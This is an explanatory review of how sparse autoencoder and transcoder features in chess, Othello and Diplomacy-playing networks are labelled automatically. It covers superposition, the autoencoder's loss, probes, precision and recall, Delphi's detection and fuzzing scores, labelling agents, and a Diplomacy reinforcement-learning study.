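# Automated labelling of sparse autoencoder features in game-playing models

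## Game-playing networks, sparse autoencoders and feature labels

A neural network that plays chess turns a position into a list of numbers at each layer, and the last layer's numbers give a move. The lists in between are the network's activations. The network learns to produce them during training, and nothing in them marks which numbers relate to the king and which to a threatened rook.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on these activations. It rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns from a stock of thousands. Each pattern, called a feature, has a fixed direction in the space of activations and a strength that varies with the input. Features start without names, and a label is a description added later, in words or in code. In automated labelling, a language model or another program writes that description. The main autoencoder in one study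 of the board game Diplomacy has about 262,000 features, far more than a person would read through.

### The players

The simplest game-playing network is a language model trained only on records of games. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trains such a model to predict the next character in 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The input is a string of moves in chess notation, with no rules or picture of the board, yet the larger of two versions makes a legal move 99.8% of the time. Othello-GPT, an earlier model of the same kind, was trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Tracking the positions of the discs helps a network predict such moves, but strategy does not, so *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues,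 2024) looks for strategic features only in chess.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random weights. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaZero's two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value is the expected result of the game. During play, a search tries out many continuations and uses both outputs to decide which ones to pursue. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero. It often finishes just behind Stockfish, which is widely considered the strongest engine, though *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports tournament wins over Stockfish with a newer network design.

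Interpretability studies usually examine the network without the search. The network is still a strong player on its own. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues put Leela's policy network above 2600 on Lichess's rating scale. Leela's network handles each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model handles words, so each square has its own activations and a feature can be active only on h7.

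The Maia networks are designed to play like people. The first version was a set of networks, one for each rating range. Maia-2 covered all levels with one network, and Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 predicts the move a human played 57.1% of the time. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of Maia-2, explains that the network receives a position and one of eleven rating categories, from below 1100 to at least 2000, and is meant to match play at that level, including mistakes. A feature that tracks a common blunder would show that such a network had learned what it was meant to learn, though the same feature would be a defect in Leela.

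The last group is language models that learn a game by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-235B on Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and conquest. Their features come from a different language model, which processes the transcripts of play, so the features describe the text of the games and only indirectly describe the player. Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train much smaller agents on simpler games.

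### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron, one number in the list, usually has no single clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Chess networks have them too. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), three chess players rated how consistently various units in Leela respond, on a scale from 1 to 5. Neurons averaged 2.05, and features from a method closely related to the sparse autoencoder averaged 4.15. The gap is wide, although three raters is a small sample.

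The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works when the features are rarely active together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, which can be adapted to chess. Suppose a network has only one number available to store two facts, "White's queen is under attack" and "Black's queen is under attack", each true in one position in a hundred and independent of the other. It sets the number to +1 if only the first fact is true, −1 if only the second is true, and 0 if neither or both are true. The first fact can then be read from the positive part of the number and the second from the negative part. This fails only when both queens are under attack, which happens in one position in ten thousand. If $p$ is the probability of each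 fact, the share of variance recovered is $1 - p/(1-p)$, here about 99%.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small artificial networks can learn superposition, representing more features than they have neurons, but said it was unclear how far this applies to real networks. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, do not prove that a network uses superposition. Two features can have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, and every neuron will then respond to both. The possibility of superposition is still a good reason to look for more directions than there are neurons, as a sparse autoencoder does.

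### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a strength for every feature; the decoder adds up the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, to give an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

$W_e$ and $W_d$ are learned tables of weights and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active with some positive strength. The columns of $W_d$ are the feature directions, each of length 1. Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

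$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the total feature strength multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use all its features on every input, and few of them would mean anything on their own.

A made-up example with two activations and three features shows the arithmetic. Feature A ("White knight on f3") has direction (1, 0), feature B ("White's queen under attack") has direction (0.6, 0.8), and feature C ("Black's queen under attack") has the direction opposite to B's, (−0.6, −0.8). The example leaves out the offsets. The activation vector is (2.2, 1.6).

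- The encoder's weights for A are (1, −0.75), which gives 2.2 − 1.2 = 1.
- Its weights for B are (0, 1.25), which gives 2.
- Its weights for C are (−0.6, −0.8), which gives −2.6, and ReLU turns that into 0.
- The decoder adds 1 × (1, 0) and 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (2.2, 1.6) back exactly.

The reconstruction error is zero, so the loss is just the penalty, which with $\lambda = 0.1$ is 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. Cutting B's strength from 2 to 1.95 would reduce the loss slightly, because it adds an error of 0.0025 but lowers the penalty by 0.005. The penalty therefore makes features look weaker than they should, a side effect that Karvonen and colleagues mention. Several later designs avoid it, for instance by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $K$ strongest features on each input.

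Real autoencoders differ mainly in size. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with between 512 and 131,072 features. The reconstruction is never perfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's own activations with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder. GPT-4's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Labels describe only the features, so they also miss any information the features leave out.

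### Transcoders

A transcoder has an encoder, a few active features and a decoder, like a sparse autoencoder, but it describes a step in the network's computation rather than what is present at one point. It is trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input. The layer is normally the MLP, the part of each block that processes every square or word separately. In the version that Lin and colleagues trained on Leela, the encoder keeps the $K$ strongest features and the decoder adds up their directions to approximate the layer's output.

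Transcoders make the connections between features easy to calculate. A transcoder feature's direct contribution to an active feature in a later layer is its current strength times a fixed number, which can be calculated from the weights. If a feature for "bishop covers h7" feeds a later feature for "mate on h7", that number gives the strength of the link in every position. Shi and colleagues caution that the number describes the transcoder, and holds for the original network only to the extent that the transcoder imitates it accurately. Published comparisons differ on whether transcoders or autoencoders are more accurate.

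### Probes look for concepts that already have names

Before sparse autoencoders, the standard tool was the linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen concept from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues used linear probes on AlphaZero. They defined a concept as any function that a programmer can compute from a position. They took the components of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, such as mobility and king safety, and wrote 116 more concepts, including forks, pins and features of pawn structure. They then trained a probe for each concept on each layer, at many points during AlphaZero's training, using positions from 100,000 recorded games.

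Two controls tested whether the probes' success was meaningful. One probe used the raw input instead of the activations, to show what the network's computation added. Another tried to predict random numbers. Many human concepts were easier to read from the inner layers than from the input, though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The team also used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's value output. Material contributed most to this prediction early in training, while king safety and mobility mattered only later.

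A probe's accuracy means little without a control of this kind. Karvonen's probes on the chess language model identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, but probes on a network with random weights reached about 75%.

Probes have three limits that controls cannot remove. First, McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, so a concept can be readable from the activations even if the network doesn't use it. Second, a low score doesn't show that the information is missing. In the example of the two queens, a linear probe recovers at most half the variance of either fact, however rare the attacks, even though the activations contain nearly all the information. Third, a probe can only find concepts that someone thought to test for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that appear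 to go beyond existing chess knowledge and so would not have been on any list of textbook concepts. Four top grandmasters improved at solving positions that illustrate them.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders reverse the order of work by producing features first and leaving the naming until afterwards. McGrath and colleagues had already begun to work this way with matrix factorisation, but such methods cannot return more directions than the layer has dimensions, which makes them unsuitable if superposition is real.

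### Scoring and testing a label

Take a feature with the label "White knight on f3". In a sample of positions it is active 100 times, and in 95 of those there is a white knight on f3. Its precision is 95%: the share of its activations that fit the label. Suppose the sample holds 190 positions with a white knight on f3. The feature is active in 95 of them, so its recall is 50%: the share of fitting cases that it catches. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean,

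$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which here comes to about 0.66. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients, so a label cannot earn a high F1 on precision alone. All three figures also depend on how strong a feature must be to count as active, and researchers have to pick that threshold.

A label's precision and recall often differ widely. For a feature in Leela labelled "the square that the chosen piece will leave", Lin and colleagues measured a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 1.7%. They attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which one concept is divided among several narrower features, such as one for a knight on f3 in the opening and another for a knight on f3 beside a castled king. Splitting can lower the loss. In the worked example above, a fourth feature in the direction of (2.2, 1.6),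 meaning "knight on f3 and queen under attack", would reconstruct the vector alone with a strength of 2.72, reducing the loss from 0.3 to 0.272. A narrow feature may therefore reflect a distinction that the network makes, or it may only be a way for the autoencoder to reduce its loss. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with two true features, where a dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

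High precision with low recall can also mean that the label is wrong. A feature might respond to one particular opening in which the white knight always stands on f3. The label "White knight on f3" would then fit every activation, but only through a spurious correlation, because the knight's position accompanies the activations without causing them.

Some features never get a label because they are dead, meaning that they are never or almost never active. A dead feature might stay at zero across a million chess positions, which leaves nothing to describe. Up to 90% of the features in a large autoencoder can die if the training does nothing to prevent it. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

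Precision and recall concern what makes a feature active. To find out what it does, researchers interfere with the network while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \, a \, d$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $a$ the feature's current strength, $d$ its direction and $\alpha$ the researcher's choice. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature. Setting $\alpha = -1$ cancels it, which is ablation: remove "mate on h7" and see whether the network still plays the queen to h7.

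Karvonen steered with probe directions instead of features. He subtracted the direction for a piece, such as a pawn on c2, and checked whether the model's next moves were legal on a board without that piece. In the larger model, the share of legal moves rose from about 41% to 92%, but the other pawns also became less distinct in the model's activations. Ablation also works on other parts of a network. Jenner and colleagues set a single connection between two squares in Leela to zero, and in more than a tenth of their puzzles this lowered the correct move's probability from, say, 50% to 18% or less.

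### Why games suit the work

Only a reader can decide whether a passage of ordinary language fits a label such as "formal disagreement". In chess, a short program can check millions of positions for a knight on f3 or a pinned bishop. Karvonen and colleagues call such a yes-or-no function of the board a board-state property. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares already give 768 of these properties, without counting pins or threats. Lichess alone offers more than 7 billion recorded games to test them on.

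Checking labels with code has limits. Researchers choose which properties to program, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, so a feature that matches none of them may be meaningless or may represent something nobody thought of. Code also becomes less useful as labels become more ambitious. It can verify a pin, or a forced mate with an engine's help, but "prepares a kingside attack" is harder to verify, and a Diplomacy label such as "offers an alliance in bad faith" again needs a reader.

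Studies of game-playing networks therefore differ in who or what writes the label. In Diplomacy it is a language model, while in most board-game studies it is a program, a decision tree, a clustering algorithm or a person applying a rule. The studies also differ in how they check the label. Some use fresh positions, a network with random weights or an ablation, and others do little or no checking. A taxonomy that sorts Leela's features into piece detectors, threats and target squares describes what one can read inside Leela, but only interventions can test whether a threat feature changes the move that Leela plays.

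## How a language model writes and scores a label

Researchers developed automated labelling on language models, so the standard procedure assumes that the input is text. A program records where each feature is active and picks some examples. A language model, the labeller, reads the examples and writes a label. A second model, the scorer, uses the label to predict where the feature is active in examples that the labeller did not see. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) released this procedure as an open-source library called Delphi in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Delphi is now a common baseline for newer methods.

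### Collecting and choosing examples

Paulo and colleagues ran language models on 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text and recorded the strength of every feature on every token. Even this much text is too little for rare features. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, about 15% were never active and about 30% were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to the model's own training data, those shares fell to 1% and 15%. The same would happen in chess, where a feature for promoting a pawn to a knight could look dead in a sample of a few thousand games.

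The program then has to choose which examples to show the labeller. Showing only the strongest ones can produce a label that is too narrow. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, is most active on the word "buffer", so a labeller shown the strongest examples wrote about things that separate or protect. At lower strengths the feature is also active on "buffs" and on the television character Buffy. A label based on a random sample of all the activations covered these weaker cases too. It scored 93% on a test called detection, explained below, against 74% for the narrow label.

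Random samples can also fail. For a feature about food and leftovers, including weaker examples led the labeller to write a vague label about prepositions and articles. That label scored 54%, barely better than guessing, while the label from the strongest examples scored 89%. Sampling from the whole range still works slightly better overall, with a median detection score of 74%, compared with 72% for the strongest examples only.

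### The prompt

Paulo and colleagues give the labeller 40 examples, each 32 tokens long. They put markers around the tokens on which the feature is active and list the activation strengths after each example. They instruct the labeller to describe concisely what the examples have in common.

Most changes to this method made little difference. Sixty examples worked no better than 40, and asking the labeller to reason step by step took longer without raising the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote labels about as good as those of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that labels a million features for about $200. Both models date from 2024, so this comparison may not hold for current ones.

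### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The first widely used score was simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 when they used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2. The scorer receives a label and a passage and predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Simulation is expensive, and researchers usually run it only on passages in which the feature is active. This makes it lenient towards broad labels. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, illustrated the problem in July 2024 with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but a scorer that marks every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation. In the terms used so far, such a label has high precision and low recall, because every activation fits it but most uses of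 "stop" leave the feature inactive. (EleutherAI swaps the two terms, since it treats the label as a prediction of the feature.)

Delphi's two main scores also use passages in which the feature is inactive. In detection, the scorer uses the label to decide whether the feature is active anywhere in each of a mixed set of passages. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the feature is active on those tokens. A label that names the right words but misses the context required for the feature to activate can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so it helps to run both.

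Both are also much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring each feature on 100 passages:

| Score | Input tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features, Llama 70B | Cost per 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
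| Simulation, one token at a time | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs probabilities that companies with closed models do not provide, so anyone using those models has to pay for the more expensive form in the last row of the table.

The savings do not seem to reduce accuracy much. People's ratings of 81 labels had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. The scores also separate real labels from meaningless ones. Labels taken from a random other feature scored about 51% on either test, and labels for an autoencoder with random weights scored about 55%. The median for real features was 76% on fuzzing and 74% on detection, so many labels still led to a lot of errors.

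Delphi draws inactive passages at random, which weakens the test. A random passage usually has nothing to do with the label, so the scorer can rule it out even when the label is imprecise. Fuzzing was meant to be stricter, but in EleutherAI's early experiments the scorer did very badly at spotting the wrongly marked examples.

### An invented chess feature

In a made-up example, a feature is active in 2,000 out of a million chess positions. The program picks 40 of these, four from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and the labeller writes "the player to move is in check".

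For the detection test, the program draws 50 new positions in which the feature is active and 50 random positions in which it is inactive. The player to move is in check in 48 of the first group and in 2 of the second. A scorer that reads the boards correctly therefore gets 48 right in each group. The detection score is the average of the two shares:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{48}{50} + \frac{48}{50}\right) = 96\%$$

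The label is poor despite this excellent score. If 4% of the positions where the feature is inactive contain a check, the million positions include 39,920 checks with the feature inactive and only 1,920 with it active. The label's recall would then be 1,920 out of 41,840, or 4.6%.

Suppose that a better label is "the player to move is in check from a knight". It fits 47 of the 50 active positions and none of the random ones, so it scores 97%, one point more than the poor label. In a harder test, the program replaces the 50 random positions with 50 in which the player is in check but the feature is inactive. The poor label is wrong about all of these and drops to 48%, slightly worse than guessing. If two of the 50 checks come from a knight, the better label is right about the other 48 and scores 95%.

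In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg studied 30 features from a language model trained on chess games that are active when the player to move is in check. One of these features seems to be specific to checks from a knight. In the comments under the post, one of the two researchers pointed out that because check is so rare, "is in check" would look like a great label for many such features, even though each feature is inactive during many checks.

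As a remedy, EleutherAI suggests taking the inactive examples from features with similar directions, which tend to be active in similar contexts. Paulo and colleagues mention earlier work in which a significant share of labels did not distinguish between such features.

### An agent that tests its own labels

Instead of relying on a fixed set of examples, a labeller could make its own. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to do this in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for alignment research. They started by checking Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. By their criteria, 19 of the 50 labels (38%) failed:

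- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input when the feature was better explained by its effect on the output.
- Two were factually wrong. One label was "short substrings", for a feature that is active on tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or too long. One needed 89 words for a feature about times in event announcements.

The agent had tools aimed at each kind of failure. It could request examples at any activation strength, as well as inactive examples that resembled active ones. It could also write its own test sentences: ones that should or should not activate the feature, pairs that differed in one respect, and edge cases meant to expose errors in the current label. Sentences about music videos, for example, showed that the word "video" was not enough to activate a feature about recorded evidence. Other tools let the agent see which next tokens the feature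 promoted, steer the model, score a draft label and save notes.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared the agent with Delphi and with human experts in interpretability, who could test prompts and steer the model themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the automated labels and did all the scoring. The results for 27 features were as follows, where the embedding score measures how similar a label is to active and inactive passages, using a model that turns text into vectors:

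| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The study's headline comparison is 82% for the agent, 84% for Delphi and 58% for the experts. This is unfair to the experts, because their figure is for detection alone, while the other two are averages of three scores. The experts averaged 67.6% on the same three scores, still clearly the lowest.

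The experts' labels scored lower than Delphi's mainly because they were more detailed. Delphi labelled one feature "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection, while the expert's label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. For another feature, the expert correctly described an effect on the output (the feature anticipates words related to applications) and scored 55%, while Delphi described the input and scored 85.5%.

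Parkhamchuk and Payne offer the experts' result as weak evidence that the features limit the scores. A feature's strongest activations often look consistent, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and much noisier. If a feature mixes several concepts, or covers only an odd fragment of one, no short label will fit it well. They also sorted the features by how much of their activation falls on a single token. The best available label averaged 91.6% for the five most concentrated features and 76.7% for the five most diffuse.

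The experts' scores are weak evidence for this conclusion. Haiku had trouble applying labels with many qualifications, so the low scores may reflect a limit of the scorer rather than the features. Paulo and colleagues found that scores depend on the scorer, with the median fuzzing score falling from 76% to 69% when they replaced Llama 70B with a model of 8 billion parameters. Both automated methods also had room for improvement, since a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat them. The gap between concentrated and diffuse features is better evidence, although it was measured on only five features in each group.

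The agent also learned little from some of its best tools. It rarely steered the model, because steering doesn't help with detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature, it reworded a label 45 times to gain 2%, without investigating further. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At those prices, labelling the 262,000 features in the Diplomacy study would cost about $100,000 to $450,000, while running both of Delphi's scores on them with Llama 70B would cost about $3,300.

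*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a second agent, whose reported results look better. The agent revises its first label up to four times, testing each version on 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 that should not. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando then ranked all the versions on seven measures. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

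However, the comparison is between one original label and up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would score highest 80% of the time by chance. Revisions of the same label tend to resemble each other, which lowers that figure, but the comparison still can't show how much the revisions helped. Comparing the original with only the final version would be fairer.

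### Labels for a feature's effect

About 15% of the features Parkhamchuk and Payne examined are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The passages that activate it share no simple property, so a labeller that sees only those passages has little to base a label on.

One can label a feature by steering the model with it and describing how the model's text changes. Paulo and colleagues score the label by checking whether a scorer model gives it a higher probability after reading the steered text than after reading normal text. They found a slight negative correlation between this score and the fuzzing score. Some features that look meaningless from their inputs therefore have effects that are easy to describe.

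Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, get labels of this kind without running any text through the model. They multiply the feature's direction by the table of weights that the language model uses to choose its next token. The result is a score for each token in the vocabulary, which measures how much the feature promotes that token. One feature's top tokens include "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", which are nearly a label already.

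Liu and Deng count a feature as having a clear meaning if its top ten tokens resemble each other and its effect falls on only a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models pass. That share depends on the thresholds they chose, but ablations show that the effects are real. They paired features that passed with similar-sized features that did not, and ablated both. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, ablating the passing feature had the larger effect on its top token.

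A feature's input and output often need different labels. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature that is active on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely", so neither "cats" nor "cute" fully describes it. Their agent writes one label for the input, one for the output and a third for the connection between them. The input and output labels differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features that had reliable labels for both.

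Liu and colleagues tested their agent on 100 features of Gemma-2-2B against one method specialised for input labels and another for output labels. The input method was *SAGE* (2025), another agent, whose instructions require at least one hypothesis about what should not activate the feature. Their agent scored 91.4% and *SAGE* scored 78.3% on a measure that combines active examples with near misses. On output labels, their agent scored 66.7%, and a method that writes a label from the changes in token probabilities scored 27.8%. A language model judged whether the output labels matched the tokens, and a second model, given the same evidence, agreed with 87.1% of its pass-or-fail decisions.

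Input and output labels can differ in game-playing networks too. When Kutasov and Steinberg strengthened all 30 of their check features together, the chess model became much more likely to begin its next move with K, the letter for the king. The input label for these features is "the player to move is in check", but the output label is closer to "move the king". For Leela, an output label would describe the moves that a feature makes more likely.

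### Labels straight from the feature's direction

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, do without examples altogether once they have trained their labeller. The labeller is a language model that receives the same short prompt for every feature. At one of its layers, they add the feature's direction to the activations of some of the prompt's tokens:

$$h' = h + \alpha \, \bar{n} \, \hat{v}$$

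Here $h$ is the activation vector on one token, $\hat{v}$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activation vectors on those tokens, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and is normally 0.2. The model then writes a label.

Without training, the model almost never labels a feature correctly. Meng and colleagues therefore trained the later layers on features that already had labels, taken from the public website Neuronpedia and filtered for quality. They tested the trained model on features left out of the training, and another model judged whether each new label agreed with Neuronpedia's. In the broadest test set, the labels agreed for 1.6% of features before training, 36.4% after 1,500 training examples and 52.3% after 48,000. Agreement was 80.5% on a smaller set of features that the autoencoder's own training prioritizes.

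With no further training, the trained labeller also worked on a second autoencoder for the same layer, with 65,000 features instead of 262,000, and reached 64.4% agreement on the broadest test set. For features from other language models, Meng and colleagues trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. This method did slightly better than a dedicated labeller for a model with 1 billion parameters (18.2% against 17.6%), but worse for one with 4 billion (32.8% against 37.6%).

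As Meng and colleagues acknowledge, these figures measure agreement with Neuronpedia's labels, not correctness. Those labels come from active examples and have the weaknesses described above. Sometimes the new label looks better. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model's is "forever", which is the top token in all the strongest examples. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a similar labeller whose training uses the feature's activations to decide which labels are better. It also tests whether a model can use the label to write text that activates the feature, which is a more direct check than agreement with an older label.

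This approach would be hard to use on a network like Leela. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model's features are best explained by the model itself and its close variants, but Leela cannot write. Meng and colleagues' map between models doesn't solve the problem either, because they train it by running the same text through both models, and Leela takes a board as input. The method also relies on matching tokens, and even a chess model that reads moves as text may split that text into different tokens than the labeller does.

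### Showing a model a board or a video frame

The usual procedure needs several changes for board games. A window of 32 tokens is often enough for ordinary text, but Karvonen's chess model reads one character at a time, so 32 tokens cover only a few moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Ba4". A window that short from the middle of a game would not show where most of the pieces are.

The labeller therefore needs the whole position, given as a picture, a grid of letters or a list of pieces and their squares. A model may misread a picture. A list avoids that problem but makes lines and diagonals harder to follow, so a program could add facts such as which pieces attack which squares.

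Marking the squares where the feature is active also helps, just as Delphi marks tokens. Monroe and colleagues found that some features in their chess network are difficult to interpret from the positions that activate them most strongly, but become clear once each activation is tied to a square. Lin and colleagues likewise interpret Leela's features from the most active squares, then check the interpretations with rules. With marked squares, both of Delphi's scores can be used for chess. The language model would judge whether a feature is active in a position for detection, and whether the marks are on the right squares for fuzzing.

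In video games, a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is travelling. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) addressed this in a test of GPT-4o as an Atari player by giving the model four frames at a time, spaced six time steps apart. The model often interpreted the game correctly but carried out its moves badly. This is mildly encouraging for labelling, which only requires interpreting the game, though the test didn't involve features.

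*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to labelling features from frames, though it studies robots instead of games. Its networks turn camera images and instructions into robot arm movements. A program picks out key moments in the arm's path and groups similar ones into events. For one of the networks, a model that can read images then receives strips of five frames and gives each event a short name and a phase, such as approach, contact or release. Separately, the program scores every feature by how closely its activation follows each event.

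The language model therefore names events, and a feature gets a description only by being active when a named event occurs. The scoring does not use the names, so an error in a name would go unnoticed. Events depend on the path of the arm, so the method misses an object that slips while the arm keeps moving normally.

One of the two robot networks had a more basic problem. It normally completed 68% of its tasks, but only 35% when Jin and colleagues replaced the activations of its last layer with the autoencoder's output, and almost none when they did this at earlier layers. This happened even though the autoencoders reproduced more than 90% of the variance. Good labels for those features would still leave out much of what the robot needs. The other network's success rate stayed above 95% in the same test.

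### A proposed loop for chess

Chess allows a different approach, in which the language model writes its label as code. A commenter proposed this under Kutasov and Steinberg's post on the forum LessWrong. It is only a suggestion, and the discussion there reports no trial of it. The loop has five steps:

1. A program collects the positions in which a feature is strongest.
2. A language model that can read images looks at the boards and writes a label.
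3. A language model turns the label into a function that takes a position and returns true or false, using an existing library of chess code.
4. The function labels a large set of positions, and a linear probe learns to predict those answers from the network's activations.
5. The program compares the probe with the feature and gives the positions where they disagree back to the language model, which writes a better label.

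The probe is useful because it gives a graded number to compare with the feature's strength, whereas the function returns only true or false. A simpler version could compare the function with the feature directly.

The main advantage over Delphi is that code replaces the scorer, so the score doesn't depend on whether a language model can apply a complicated label. In the invented example, the first function would test for check. It would return true in 41,840 positions, but the feature would be inactive in 39,920 of them. In a sample of these failures, few of the checks would come from a knight, so the language model could add the condition that the check must come from a knight.

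Kutasov and Steinberg had already done part of this by hand. They wrote functions for a few facts about a check, such as which piece attacks the king and from which direction, and kept the facts that held in most of the positions that activated a feature most strongly. This method can only find combinations of facts that they thought to include. A language model could write new functions when the old ones fail.

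The commenter who replied to the proposal warned that, because checks are rare, testing on equal numbers of active and random positions would make the first crude function look so good that the loop might stop there. The sample needs many more checks than occur naturally, so that it includes the failures the language model must correct. The commenter also predicted that the functions would be either long or low in recall, because of how current autoencoders divide up concepts. Leela's feature for the square that a piece will leave already has a label with very low recall, although that label did not come from such a loop.

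## Diplomacy: labels grouped into behaviours

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players each control one power, and the first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. All players give their orders at the same time. In the full-press version, they also exchange messages before each move, so they can form alliances and break them. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) presents software that describes the board in text, which lets an ordinary language model play a full game.

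In a February 2026 study, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on Diplomacy with reinforcement learning, then used labels generated by a language model to find out how training had changed its behaviour. The study is the most extensive use so far of such labels on a trained player.

The model always plays France. According to Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL*, the developer's description of what appears to be the more successful of two training runs, its six opponents are copies of Grok-4-fast that do not learn. The reward has several parts:

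- 1 point for each supply centre gained, and −1 for each one lost
- 0.2 points per phase for each centre above the three that France starts with
- 0.02 points for each message sent in a movement phase, and −0.05 for each message in other phases
- −0.1 points for each badly formed command

The training method, GRPO, plays a group of $K = 16$ games from the same starting conditions and compares each game's total reward $R_i$ with the group's average:

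$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j$$

The update makes choices in games with a positive $A_i$ more likely and choices in games with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Each training step uses eight groups, or 128 games, so two runs of 25 steps produced 6,400 transcripts, which Yan and colleagues call trajectories. Only one run improved. Their main dataset is 900 transcripts from that run, with six games from each of six groups at every step.

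Good Start Labs reports that the average reward rose from 2.20 to 7.01 and the average number of centres from 3.93 to 4.87. There was no separate evaluation, and part of the reward gain may come from sending more messages. The average game grew from 117 turns to 221. If each extra turn included one rewarded message, the extra messages would account for about 2.1 of the 4.8 points gained.

### Features from a different model

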